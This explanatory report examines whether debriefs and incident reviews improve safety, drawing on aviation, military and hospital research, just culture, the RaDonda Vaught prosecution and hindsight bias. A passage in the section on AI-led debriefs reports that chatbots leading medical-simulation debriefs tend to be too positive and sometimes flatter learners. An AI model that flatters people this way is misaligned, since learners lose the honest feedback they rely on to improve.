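Crews have more to fear from recordings than from reports, because they can't choose what the aircraft records. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, therefore bars the FAA from using data from an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Legal protection may not be enough to keep crews' trust. *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a Flight Safety Foundation report on a conference of about 240 aviation professionals, warns that employees may come to see the analysis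 as surveillance.

Participants at the conference also discussed how airlines use their data. Early reporting systems struggled to get enough information, but many organisations are now "data rich and insight poor". Some already use AI to look for patterns in reports and recordings. Participants wanted experts to check the results and people to remain responsible for decisions, partly because AI can present a correlation without enough evidence that one thing caused the other.

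### From a warning to a rule

Knowing about a hazard is often not enough to get a rule changed. Years before Flight 514 crashed, both the US Air Force and TWA itself had told the FAA that pilots might misunderstand "cleared for the approach". The FAA's response took about five years:

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 21 December 1970 | Told controllers that some pilots misunderstood the clearance, and to take care when high ground made an early descent unsafe |
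| 1 June 1971 | Cancelled the notice, having planned to move its instructions into the controllers' handbooks |
| 1 December 1974 | (Flight 514 crashed) |
| By 26 November 1975 | Amended its regulations to stress that a pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once |

The amended regulation is a fairly weak corrective action because it works only if pilots realise that they are unsure. The captain of Flight 514 had doubts, but he settled them by talking to his crew. A radar system that warns the controller when an aircraft is too low would help even a crew with no doubts. Before the crash, the NTSB had recommended using the altitude readings on controllers' radar to help keep aircraft from flying into the ground. The controller noticed Flight 514's altitude reading of 2,000 feet and called the crew, but the aircraft had already crashed. By the time the NTSB adopted its report,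 almost a year later, the FAA was taking steps to install an automatic warning.

The NTSB can't order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt a recommendation. Even when the FAA agrees with one, it has to follow the government's rulemaking procedure. The National Academies suggested that the NTSB and FAA form a joint technical team to work out how each recommendation could fit into that procedure.

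NTSB staff track what happens to each recommendation, but the agency's description of its process doesn't give the share that recipients adopt. Even a high share could include recommendations adopted after long delays. The radar warning, for example, would count as adopted, though it came too late to save the 92 people on Flight 514.

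## Do debriefs improve performance?

Airlines have too few crashes to show whether a review prevents the next one. Debriefs are much easier to study when people can repeat the task. Researchers have teams do an exercise, let some of them debrief, and compare how well all the teams do the next time. Psychologists have done two meta-analyses, each of which averages the results of many such studies.

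Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli published the first meta-analysis in 2013. They included only debriefs that met the strict four-part definition. Their search found 1,561 references, from which 31 studies qualified. These studies contained 46 samples totaling 2,136 individuals and teams, and the average debrief lasted 18 minutes. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (d). The effect was similar for teams (0.66) and individuals (0.71), and for medical (0.66) and other samples (0.69).

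Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of d = 0.79. This average measures something slightly different from Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's, which covers only performance. Paul (2021), in *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for American child welfare agencies, explains that Keiser and Arthur also looked at what people knew afterwards, how well they communicated and how satisfied or confident they felt. The two meta-analyses probably also share many studies, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first.

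### What "25% better" means

To calculate d, researchers take the difference between two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores usually vary:

d = (average with debrief − average without debrief) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that teams without a debrief average 100 points on an exercise, with a standard deviation of 10. A d of 0.67 means that debriefed teams average 106.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed team does better than about 75% of teams without a debrief, compared with 50% for the average team without one. The two groups still overlap a good deal, so a randomly chosen team without a debrief would beat a randomly chosen debriefed team about a third of the time.

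This shift in rank is the source of the claim that debriefs improve performance by 25%. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli worded it that way themselves, and others have repeated it. Allen and colleagues write that good debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25%, and Muñoz and colleagues (2022), who study how skills fade after training, cite a "25% performance improvement". But in the example above, the teams' scores rose by less than 7%. The percentages in the 2013 tables match the shift in rank all the way through:

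| Kind of debrief | d | Rank of the average debriefed team or person | "Improvement" in the 2013 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 | 60th percentile | 10% |
| All debriefs | 0.67 | 75th percentile | 25% |
| Team debriefs, judged by team performance | 1.20 | 88th percentile | 38% |

On this scale, no training could improve performance by more than 50%, because a team that starts in the middle can only pass the half of teams ahead of it. The gain in output depends on how much teams differ to begin with. If the standard deviation in the example were 37 points instead of 10, a d of 0.67 would mean about 25% more points. The wording could easily lead a manager to expect, wrongly, that every team will get a quarter more done after an 18-minute meeting.

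Even the 0.67 may be a little high. Three of the samples had enormous effects (d between 2.8 and 4.7), and without them the average falls to 0.54, or about the 71st percentile. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the methods of those three studies to explain the results, so they kept the studies in their main figures. The lower number seems safer to plan with, and it is still a large effect for a short meeting.

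### What makes a debrief work better

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli expected debriefs to help most when their focus matched what researchers measured afterwards. Debriefs that aimed to improve the team had a d of 1.20 when researchers scored the team and 0.41 when they scored its members individually. But the 1.20 comes from ten samples, including two of the three with enormous effects. Without those two, it drops to 0.55 and most of the gap disappears. It still makes sense to judge a team debrief by what the team does, but the evidence that matching the measure to the focus matters much is weak.

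For other features of a debrief, the two meta-analyses often disagree:

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur, as Paul summarises them |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator | d of 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Individuals learn more from a review led by an expert, teams from one they lead themselves |
| Structure | 0.69 for highly structured debriefs, 0.54 for moderately structured ones and 0.32 for one unstructured sample | Makes no difference |
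| Recordings and similar aids | 0.66 with them and 0.62 without, but only six samples had none | Reviews work better with them, though individuals with an expert need them less |
| Length | No relation to the effect | Reviews of more than 20 minutes suit individuals better than teams |

The first row has only two samples on one side of the comparison, so it is very weak evidence that a facilitator makes a debrief three times as effective, though people sometimes quote it for that claim. Keiser and Arthur's result for teams is more interesting because the Army and the airlines put so much effort into training people to lead reviews. One possible explanation is that team members already hold most of the information between them, whereas someone working alone needs an outsider to point out what they missed. A poor facilitator can also do harm by talking too much, as many did in the Army and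 airline sessions that researchers recorded.

*Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomised pilot study from 2026, also found that teams can manage without a facilitator. Participants either debriefed with a facilitator or guided themselves. Both groups improved by about the same amount in teamwork and in following the standard order for examining a sick child, but only the self-guided group became significantly faster at the critical steps. Participants who had a facilitator still rated their debrief as more effective. Many studies of debriefs measure little except such ratings, which in this trial would have wrongly suggested that facilitated debriefs improved performance more.

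The disagreement about recordings is harder to explain. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli suggest that the debriefs in research studies may have been so well run that video added little. Recordings probably matter more when nobody saw the whole event, as in a dogfight or a large exercise. Keiser (2024), in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, examined 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies. In 92% of them, participants used technology to perform the task, for example in a simulator, but technology helped to give them feedback in only 52%. Many researchers had the equipment to record what happened but apparently did not use it in the review. Keiser found little guidance on how to do so.

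The effect of a debrief may also depend on the kind of task. *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (Keiser and Arthur, 2022) is a separate study of which tasks and forms of training help or hinder a review, so an average across all debriefs is at best a rough guide to any particular job.

### Reviewing what went right

Most reviews concentrate on mistakes, and airline instructors tended to cut the debrief short after a good flight. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) tested whether neglecting successes misses a chance to learn. They studied 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite Israeli unit, where failing the final test could mean dismissal. Each soldier memorised a route of about five points, then walked it alone for several hours without looking at a map. His score depended almost entirely on how many points he found and how fast.

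After each exercise, a commander debriefed each soldier individually for about 15 minutes. One company kept to the unit's usual method, in which commanders asked only about problems and failures. In the other, commanders also asked which decisions had led to success and what the soldier should keep doing. The companies trained a week apart so that they could not compare notes. These were their average scores on three successive exercises, each more difficult than the last:

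| Exercise | Failures only | Failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both its successes and its failures improved by 30 points, against 17 for the company that reviewed only its failures. But the first company started 8 points behind, and groups that start low often improve more anyway. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company rather than just catching up, but it finished only 5 points ahead, a d of about 0.2. If the two methods worked equally well, chance would produce a difference in improvement this large about one time in twenty, so the result is borderline.

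The interviews are more convincing. The researchers asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure, and counted the causes they gave. Before the experiment, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, those who had reviewed their successes gave more than seven causes for a success, while the others still gave four. Two months later, the second company switched to the new method, and its soldiers then also gave about seven causes for a success. Soldiers who had reviewed their successes also more often attributed them to how they had planned and studied the route, which they could do again.

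The experiment did not test whether a review is better than no review, because the army refused to leave any soldiers without one. It also refused to let a group review only its successes. The researchers had to assign whole companies rather than individual soldiers, although the army had originally placed soldiers in the companies at random. Davidi sat in on every review and knew which result the theory predicted. Still, asking about successes did not lengthen the reviews, and a soldier who found a point by luck benefits from learning that before the next exercise.

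### How far the studies can be trusted

Groups usually improve when they repeat a task, even without a debrief. In 29 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice could account for part of the gain. Newer work has the same problem. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface (2025)* compared three versions of a short review for teams of people and robots. All the teams improved, with no significant difference between versions, so the reviews may all have helped or the teams may have improved through practice alone.

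But practice cannot be the whole explanation. The effect was at least as large in the 17 samples that had a separate group without a debrief (d = 0.72, or 0.52 without the extreme results). Some of these studies did not assign people at random, so the teams that debriefed may sometimes have been more motivated.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on how researchers measured performance. The average d was 1.07 for ratings, including self-ratings, and 0.58 for objective measures such as simulator scores. Assessors who know that a team has debriefed may expect improvement, which could raise their ratings but wouldn't affect a simulator score.

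Studies that find no effect may also go unpublished. Only two of the 31 studies in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis were unpublished. They calculated that 108 missing studies with no effect would pull the average below 0.20, but only 16 would pull it below 0.50. ACU's *Debriefing*, a guide for university teachers, reports that tests for publication bias in the later meta-analysis gave mixed results, and it rates that evidence as lower in quality than the 2013 paper's. Missing studies may therefore have inflated the averages somewhat, but they probably don't account for the whole effect.

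The larger worry is that 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. The six from real work had an average d of 0.56, which is encouraging but rests on few cases. Participants are also often students. In *Comparing two post-resuscitation debriefing frameworks* (2026), for example, the resuscitation teams consisted of medical students, and the researchers led the debriefs. Results from students may not apply to experienced nurses, who have less to learn and more colleagues to be embarrassed in front of.

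In one of the larger field studies, Miriam Erez and colleagues followed 250 surgical teams. Teams whose members had been through more guided reviews finished operations sooner, apparently because they helped one another and shared the work more. The link was strongest for complex operations. In some cases, these teams also had fewer adverse events.

### After real cardiac arrests

Hospitals treat enough cardiac arrests to compare survival with and without debriefs. In *Debriefing of clinical resuscitation performance*, a draft review for the international committee on resuscitation, Nabecker, Cortegiani and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of debriefs after real arrests, none of them a randomised trial. Six of the studies, with more than 46,000 patients in total, reported how many survived to leave hospital, and four of those six found no effect.

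In the most favourable study, from a children's intensive care unit, 52% of patients survived after staff began holding debriefs, compared with 33% before, though chance could just about explain the difference. Half of the children survived with good brain function, compared with 29% earlier. In a British study, the odds of survival with good brain function were slightly higher when staff debriefed straight after the cardiac arrest than when they held no debrief, but about 30% lower when they debriefed later. Nabecker and colleagues conclude that debriefing had either no effect or a good one, which is hard to reconcile with the lower odds after later debriefs.

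Discussing a cardiac arrest a week later is unlikely to harm the next patient. Hospitals that hold late debriefs probably differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Such differences could also explain the good results in other studies. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and give only a weak recommendation to hold debriefs, where a hospital has the resources.

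A hospital group could probably get better evidence by introducing debriefs at randomly chosen sites and comparing survival. But most institutions seldom debrief after an arrest, according to *Data-informed debriefing for cardiopulmonary arrest* (2023), so many programmes are still trying to get staff to hold the meetings. Bux (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Timely Debrief Sessions after Cardiac Arrests and Endotracheal Intubations*, comments on a children's emergency department that greatly increased its number of completed debriefs. The project measured whether staff held debriefs but did not measure whether more children recovered.

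### Debriefs led by AI

An AI system could in principle debrief every team after every exercise, which no hospital has enough facilitators to do. Alnazawi and Almarhabi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to support debriefing in simulation-based healthcare education*, found seven studies of AI in debriefs after medical simulations. Most tested whether the software worked and whether people liked it. In one, software timed 15 novice instructors and found that they did 56% of the talking, much like the airline instructors of the 1990s. In another, 52 nursing students talked through a simulation with an AI that led the debrief by voice, and the time they spent doing so was not significantly related to their grades.

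*AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing* (Stocks, Place and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots leading debriefs tend to be too positive and sometimes flatter the learner. This is a serious fault in a debriefer, although many learners remained self-critical. Some of the research used versions of ChatGPT that have since been replaced, so newer models may be blunter. The best results come from a different kind of system, which tracks a trainee's instruments in a virtual operation and reports on each movement. In a randomised trial, trainees who used it performed better than those taught remotely by an expert. But a report on hand movements is only feedback, which the strict definition of a debrief excludes.

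The evidence outside medicine is similar. *LogiDebrief (2025)* describes an AI system that reviews how emergency call-takers handle calls. Twenty-seven people compared its feedback with a human reviewer's, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's feedback as 52% better explained. Nineteen of them were trainees and only one had worked as an active call-taker. The ratings also don't show whether anyone handled the next call better. *Teaming in the AI Era (2025)* measured the performance of teams in a one-hour experiment, in which an AI analysed their conversation and gave feedback between rounds. Teams with the AI were more satisfied and more willing to work together again, but scored only slightly higher on the task than teams without it (62% against 60.4%).

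AI may be more useful for checking debriefs than for leading them. In *Use of Large Language Models for Structured Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis*, Pico, Bouhadiba and colleagues (2026) had language models grade debriefs on a standard scale. A hospital could use such grades to find facilitators who lecture, if someone first confirms that debriefs with high grades lead to better work.

### Why this does not show that reviews prevent disasters

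In nearly all of these studies, people did a task, talked about it and soon did something very similar. The results may not apply to disasters, which may come years after the last one of their kind and have causes that never occurred together before. For example, a team that has learned to restart a simulated heart faster is not necessarily better at noticing that someone connected the wrong gas supply.

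Feedback is also clearer in an experiment. A soldier on the navigation course knew whether he had found the point, and Ellis and Davidi limit their conclusions to tasks with definite right and wrong answers. In dangerous work, people can take a bad risk many times without harm. A crew that lands safely after cutting its fuel reserve may hold an honest, well-run debrief and still conclude that the reserve was larger than necessary.

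The effect size d measures the change in average performance, but disasters happen at the extreme. Suppose a disaster occurs when a team's performance falls below a very low threshold, which happens once in a thousand attempts. If performance follows a bell curve and debriefs raise every team's performance by 0.67 standard deviations, disasters become about twelve times rarer. But if debriefs also increase the standard deviation by 25%, perhaps because some teams draw the wrong lesson, disasters become more common, at about one in 760, despite the same rise in the average. The meta-analyses cannot distinguish between these cases. Even if all 2,136 individuals and teams in the 2013 analysis made one attempt each, a risk of one in a thousand would produce only about two such failures.

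If a lapse is known to contribute to accidents and debriefs make it rarer, there is good reason to think they make accidents rarer too. Supporters of crew resource management make the same indirect argument. But a debrief mainly helps the people who were in the room, and the next accident may happen to someone else, as when the TWA crew repeated the United crew's mistake near Dulles.

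## Why do people hide mistakes, and what gets them to speak?

A debrief is useful only if participants say what they did, and many keep quiet. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, discovered how much the willingness to speak up varies between groups while she was studying something else.

### The wards with the most errors

When Edmondson studied eight units in two city teaching hospitals, the units that rated their nurse managers most highly tended to have the most drug errors, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected units with good leaders and good teamwork to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson surveyed the staff about their managers and colleagues. The investigators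 found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. The rank correlation between error rates and manager ratings was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for how sick each unit's patients were. She began to suspect that the best-led units hid fewer errors rather than making more. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the stricter units, who said after an error, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with their staff.

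Edmondson also compared errors by how the investigators had learned of them. For errors known only because somebody volunteered them, the correlation with good coaching by the manager was 0.79. For errors the investigators also found in the charts, where detection depends less on people's willingness to speak, it was 0.31. The difference supports her explanation, though she studied only eight units. It doesn't show that the open units made fewer errors, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected.

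A low count of reports can therefore be a bad sign. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 15 of them, while another makes 40 and reports 4. A manager who sees only the reports will praise the second ward. If the manager then sets a target of fewer reports, the easiest way for the first ward to meet it is to stop reporting. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, cites testimony to Congress that hospitals' reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. At that rate, a hospital with 30 reports of major errors has had at least 1,000. To tell whether a ward makes few errors or just reports few, the manager needs a count that doesn't depend on voluntary reports, such as a review of charts.

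### Psychological safety

Edmondson later called what the open units had "psychological safety." *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as the shared belief of a team's members that they can safely take risks in front of one another. A nurse takes such a risk when she admits an error or asks a question that might sound stupid. Members of a psychologically safe team need not be especially close, and close friends may avoid disagreeing with one another. Psychological safety also doesn't mean low standards or constant cheerfulness.

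Edmondson tested the idea at an office furniture company with about 5,000 employees. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes a survey of 427 members of 51 teams, in which managers from outside each team also rated how well it learned and performed. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much teams said they learned, and 35% of the variation in the managers' ratings of their learning. The second figure is more trustworthy because a contented team may rate itself highly on everything. Teams' confidence in their own ability explained little more of the variation once Edmondson took psychological safety into account. People seemed to speak up because they expected colleagues to react well, whether or not they thought the team was good at its job.

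Members of one furniture-staining team used to respond to criticism by looking for faults in the critic. By the time of the study, they thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. They also showed parts to outsiders without mentioning what worried them, to get an unprompted opinion.

Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so she could not tell whether feeling safe led teams to learn or learning well led them to feel safe. Frazier and colleagues pooled many later studies in a 2017 meta-analysis. According to the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, they confirmed most of the links they expected between psychological safety and its supposed causes and effects, but many were only moderate. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses* summarises a review of 42 studies, which found that whether nurses reported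 a drug error depended mainly on how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The healthcare research agency AHRQ runs a survey that asks American hospital staff what happens in their own units. Famolaro, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0*, report answers from 87,856 people at 172 hospitals:

| What staff said about their unit | Average share |
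|---|---|
| People usually speak up about something that may harm patients' care | 83% |
| They usually speak up when someone with more authority does something unsafe | 72% |
| They usually report a mistake that reached a patient but did no harm | 83% |
| They usually report a mistake that someone caught before it reached the patient | 65% |
| Staff do not feel that their mistakes count against them | 62% |
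| A report does not feel like writing up the person instead of the problem | 58% |

Rank makes a clear difference (second row), as it did in the cockpit of Flight 173. Staff are also less likely to report near misses (fourth row), which hospitals could learn from without a patient being harmed.

Loyalty also keeps people quiet, though its effect is harder to measure. An honest account of one's own mistake usually includes somebody else's, so a nurse who explains why she gave the wrong dose may have to say that a friend misread the order to her. Surgeons also have a reputation to protect, because their colleagues send them patients. American doctors and nurses have to think about lawsuits too, because peer-review privilege does not cover the facts of a case.

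Some organisations make this worse by using one meeting to both teach and judge people. The senior surgeons Bosk studied heard residents explain their complications and also decided which residents would have careers. A resident in that position has to guess how a frank answer will affect him.

People also stay silent because reporting takes time, and promising not to punish them doesn't solve that problem. In *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* (Becker's Hospital Review), a manager at Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, said that staff found it hard to file reports during the Covid pandemic. The group later connected its reporting system to patients' electronic records so that staff no longer had to switch between the two.

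### Honest error, shortcuts and recklessness

A hospital that promised never to punish anyone might hear about more mistakes, but it would also have to keep a nurse who came to work drunk. A just culture is a compromise, in which staff can admit honest errors safely but still answer for recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, brought the idea to American hospitals. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he distinguishes three kinds of behaviour:

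- **Human error** is doing something one did not mean to do, such as drifting over the speed limit. The organisation should look for ways to make the error less likely.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or thinks is justified, such as not checking a patient's identity because the nurse knows him. Managers should coach the person and find out why the shortcut is tempting.
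- **Reckless behaviour** is choosing to put others in danger, like driving drunk. Marx thinks punishment is appropriate here.

In this scheme, the amount of harm does not matter. Marx describes a Texas hospital where it did. The hospital gave nurses points for each drug error, including 5 for the outcome if the error did no harm and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. A careful nurse whose single mistake killed a patient could therefore be dismissed, while a drunk nurse whose error happened to do no harm stayed. Most people seem to judge this way by instinct. At an organisation described on PSNet, staff judged the same behaviour more harshly when they heard that it had caused harm.

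The British psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a colleague with similar training might have made the same mistake in the same situation, knowing only what the person involved knew then. If so, punishing that person will not make others in that situation safer.

### Three cases from the blood bank

Marx works through three cases from hospital transfusion services. In the first, a technologist goes to fetch two units of blood that a patient had donated for his own use. Someone interrupts her with a question, and afterward she takes two units from other donors instead. A colleague sees a warning on the computer and catches the mistake. Anyone might forget a detail after an interruption, so this is human error. Marx suggests that staff look at the order again after any interruption, the way many pilots restart a checklist.

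In another, a technologist needs a second person to check a unit of blood before it goes to the patient. Only her supervisor is free, and the two don't get on, so she forges an absent colleague's initials and sends the blood. It is the right blood, but she knew what the check was for and skipped it for a reason that had nothing to do with the patient. Few colleagues would have done the same. Her conduct was reckless, and she should face discipline even though nobody was harmed.

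In the hard case, a new member of staff takes blood samples early in the morning. She checks the patient's identity, but the bright lights annoy the patient, so she quickly turns them off and takes the tubes to the nurses' station to label them, though she knows the rule is to label them at the bedside. While she is working, a nurse puts down an unlabelled tube from someone else. The new staff member mistakes it for one of her own that has rolled away and labels it with her patient's name. The hospital uses that tube to choose blood for the patient's transfusion, and the patient has a moderately severe reaction.

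She broke a rule deliberately, and a patient suffered as a result. But she was trying to be kind, had already confirmed who the patient was and did not know that another tube would appear. If her colleagues often label tubes at the station, she passes the substitution test, and disciplining her would leave the habit in place. If nobody else does it, a supervisor should probably still coach her rather than punish her, because she did not see the danger. Printing labels at the bedside would help in either case.

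Marx also asks what she would have said if she had expected punishment for breaking the rule. She might well have told the hospital that she followed the procedure and couldn't explain the mix-up. The hospital would then have learned nothing about labelling at the station.

The substitution test has a weakness, though, because a whole group can drift into bad habits. Marx thinks doctors on their rounds follow the national hand-washing rules only about half the time. A doctor who skips hand-washing would easily pass the test because many colleagues do the same, but outsiders might reasonably call the practice reckless. Under the test, it would be unfair to punish that one doctor, but the hospital still has to deal with the practice.

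### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to an automated cabinet for the sedative Versed. She typed "VE", not realising that the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not come up, she used an override that gave access to more drugs and typed "VE" again. This time she took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and the patient, Charlene Murphey, died.

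AACN (2022), the critical-care nurses' association, stresses that Vaught told her supervisors about the mistake immediately. The hospital dismissed her but did not tell the county medical examiner about the drug error. An anonymous whistleblower alerted the authorities the following October. Tennessee's health department decided later that month not to discipline her, according to a timeline from UT CLE. Prosecutors then charged her with reckless homicide, and the state took away her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser crime, and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

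Prosecutors said RaDonda Vaught had made ten errors and overlooked a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The district attorney's office told Reporting Texas (2022) that the verdict was not an indictment of nursing, and that the jury had found that Vaught repeatedly chose to ignore her training. Her lawyer replied that overriding the drug cabinet was common at the time, according to Fortune (2022). KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* reports that three professional associations called the conviction a "dangerous precedent".

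The override was probably excusable under the substitution test. Missing the warning is harder to excuse, though a distracted person can look at a label without taking it in. Missing it would be negligence, a failure to notice a danger she should have noticed. The jury apparently took a similar view of the death, since it did not convict her of reckless homicide. Many organisations that apply just culture would not punish negligence alone.

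Lawyers disagree about whether carelessness should be punished. Some argue that the threat of punishment cannot deter people who don't realise they are creating a risk. Others argue that people who know they could be punished for carelessness have an extra reason to check before they act. Marx accepts that discipline may sharpen attention but thinks an organisation gains more from hearing about the error. He cites large falls in accidents in aviation and industry, where people can report mistakes safely, but safer equipment and better training may explain much of those falls.

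### Did the verdict reduce reporting?

Many experts and some nurses predicted that nurses would report fewer errors after the verdict. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months that followed. Nearly all said that Vaught had suffered severely despite reporting her error as the rules required. Some described being disciplined or threatened with discipline for small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Some also said they would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if a patient had to wait for a written one. The nurses were volunteers, recruited partly by word of mouth, and the researchers asked about their fears but did not count how many errors they reported.

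The few available figures do not show that staff reported fewer errors after the verdict. A year later, Hackensack Meridian and the Cleveland Clinic told Becker's that staff were reporting more. Other changes may explain the increase, since the pandemic had eased and Hackensack had made reporting simpler and begun rewarding staff for "good catches". In AHRQ's survey, the average score for how fairly units respond to errors was 64% in 2021 and, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, the same in 2024. But hospitals choose whether to submit their results, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, and many more did so in 2024, so the two averages cover different hospitals. The verdict may still have discouraged nurses in some places from speaking up, particularly in Tennessee, but no one seems to have measured this.

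In March 2024, without waiting for evidence, Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from prosecution for unintended errors, with exceptions for wilful or malicious acts. Some hospitals and manufacturers have changed their drug cabinets so that staff must type five letters of a drug's name during an override. This is a strong corrective action, because typing "VE" would no longer be enough to bring up vecuronium.

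### Who draws the line?

Critics of "blameless" reviews argue that they can protect negligent people and neglect the victims. Murphey's case gives them some support. Her family's settlement with the hospital barred them from discussing the death, and the public learned of the error only because of the whistleblower. A family may want a full explanation and someone who will answer for the death, as well as a safer drug cabinet. Marx's solution is to separate compensation from blame, but this is only partial because money does not give a family an explanation. In New Zealand, for example, a state scheme pays patients injured by medical errors, so they do not need to sue the doctor, and they can complain to the regulator if they think the doctor was reckless.

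Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects for a different reason. He argues that who draws the line between honest error and misconduct matters more than where it lies. Usually a manager draws it, and that manager may have written the rota that left the ward short of staff and may find it convenient to conclude that a nurse was reckless. Marx himself admits that hospitals judge doctors and nurses very differently for the same failure to wash their hands.

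Even a fair-minded manager can find it hard to decide whether someone deserves punishment. In *Defining reckless behavior hard with just culture*, the risk manager Grena Porto gives the example of a night nurse who repeatedly fails to phone doctors with important questions, despite warnings. She may have learned that the doctors shout at anyone who wakes them, and a manager who didn't ask why she hadn't called would take her for defiant and punish the wrong person. A panel that includes the nurse's peers would be more likely to think of this, though peers may also protect one another.

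### Keeping learning apart from discipline

A common reply to both objections is to run two processes. People speak freely in a review that cannot lead to punishment, while a separate body handles discipline with evidence it gathers itself. The FAA treats pilots' reports to NASA this way. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately can still lose his licence if the FAA proves the case without his report, and other pilots can still read about what he did.

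This works best when there is other evidence, such as a radar recording. Probably only the woman who mislabelled the tube knew that she had labelled it at the nurses' station. If she admits this in a confidential review, the hospital must either keep its promise and not discipline her, or break it and hear less from everyone else. The usual compromise is to exclude crimes and deliberate acts from the promise. But people then have to judge, before they speak, whether others will think their shortcut was deliberate.

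The separation also depends on different people running the two processes. On a small ward, the manager who leads the debrief may also write a nurse's appraisal, and she will remember what the nurse said. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, says that many hospitals claim to have a just culture but still punish people under their personnel policies in ways that discourage them from speaking.

A hospital also cannot promise staff that they won't be prosecuted. Even if Vaught's employer had kept her on and reviewed the error without blame, the state could still have charged her. An honest facilitator would therefore tell staff at the start who might later obtain what they say, even though some will then say less.

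## Why do so many reviews change so little?

At one large hospital, a patient having a routine cataract operation received the wrong artificial lens. Staff soon noticed, and a second operation corrected the mistake. The hospital investigated and drew up an action plan, but a year later a different surgeon there put the wrong lens into another patient. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) uses the case as an example of a hospital failing to learn from an error it had investigated. Fear of blame ruins many reviews, but reviews can also fail when everyone has spoken honestly.

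### Judging with hindsight

Investigators know how the event ended, and the people they are judging did not. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the classic experiments. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had really happened, and each group got a different one. These were some of the average estimates:

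| What students were told | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% |
| The British won | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| The Gurkhas won | 30.3% | 38.4% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had been told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they were told also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage about the British and the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 5.78 if they had been told the British won and 4.11 if they had been told the Gurkhas won.

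Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 other students how each event had ended and asked them to answer as if they did not know. The effect shrank only to 9.2 points, and that reduction could be due to chance. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and they were off by almost as much.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's replication database lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found a clear effect (d = 0.60), and records two smaller projects, from 2024 and 2025, as failed replications.

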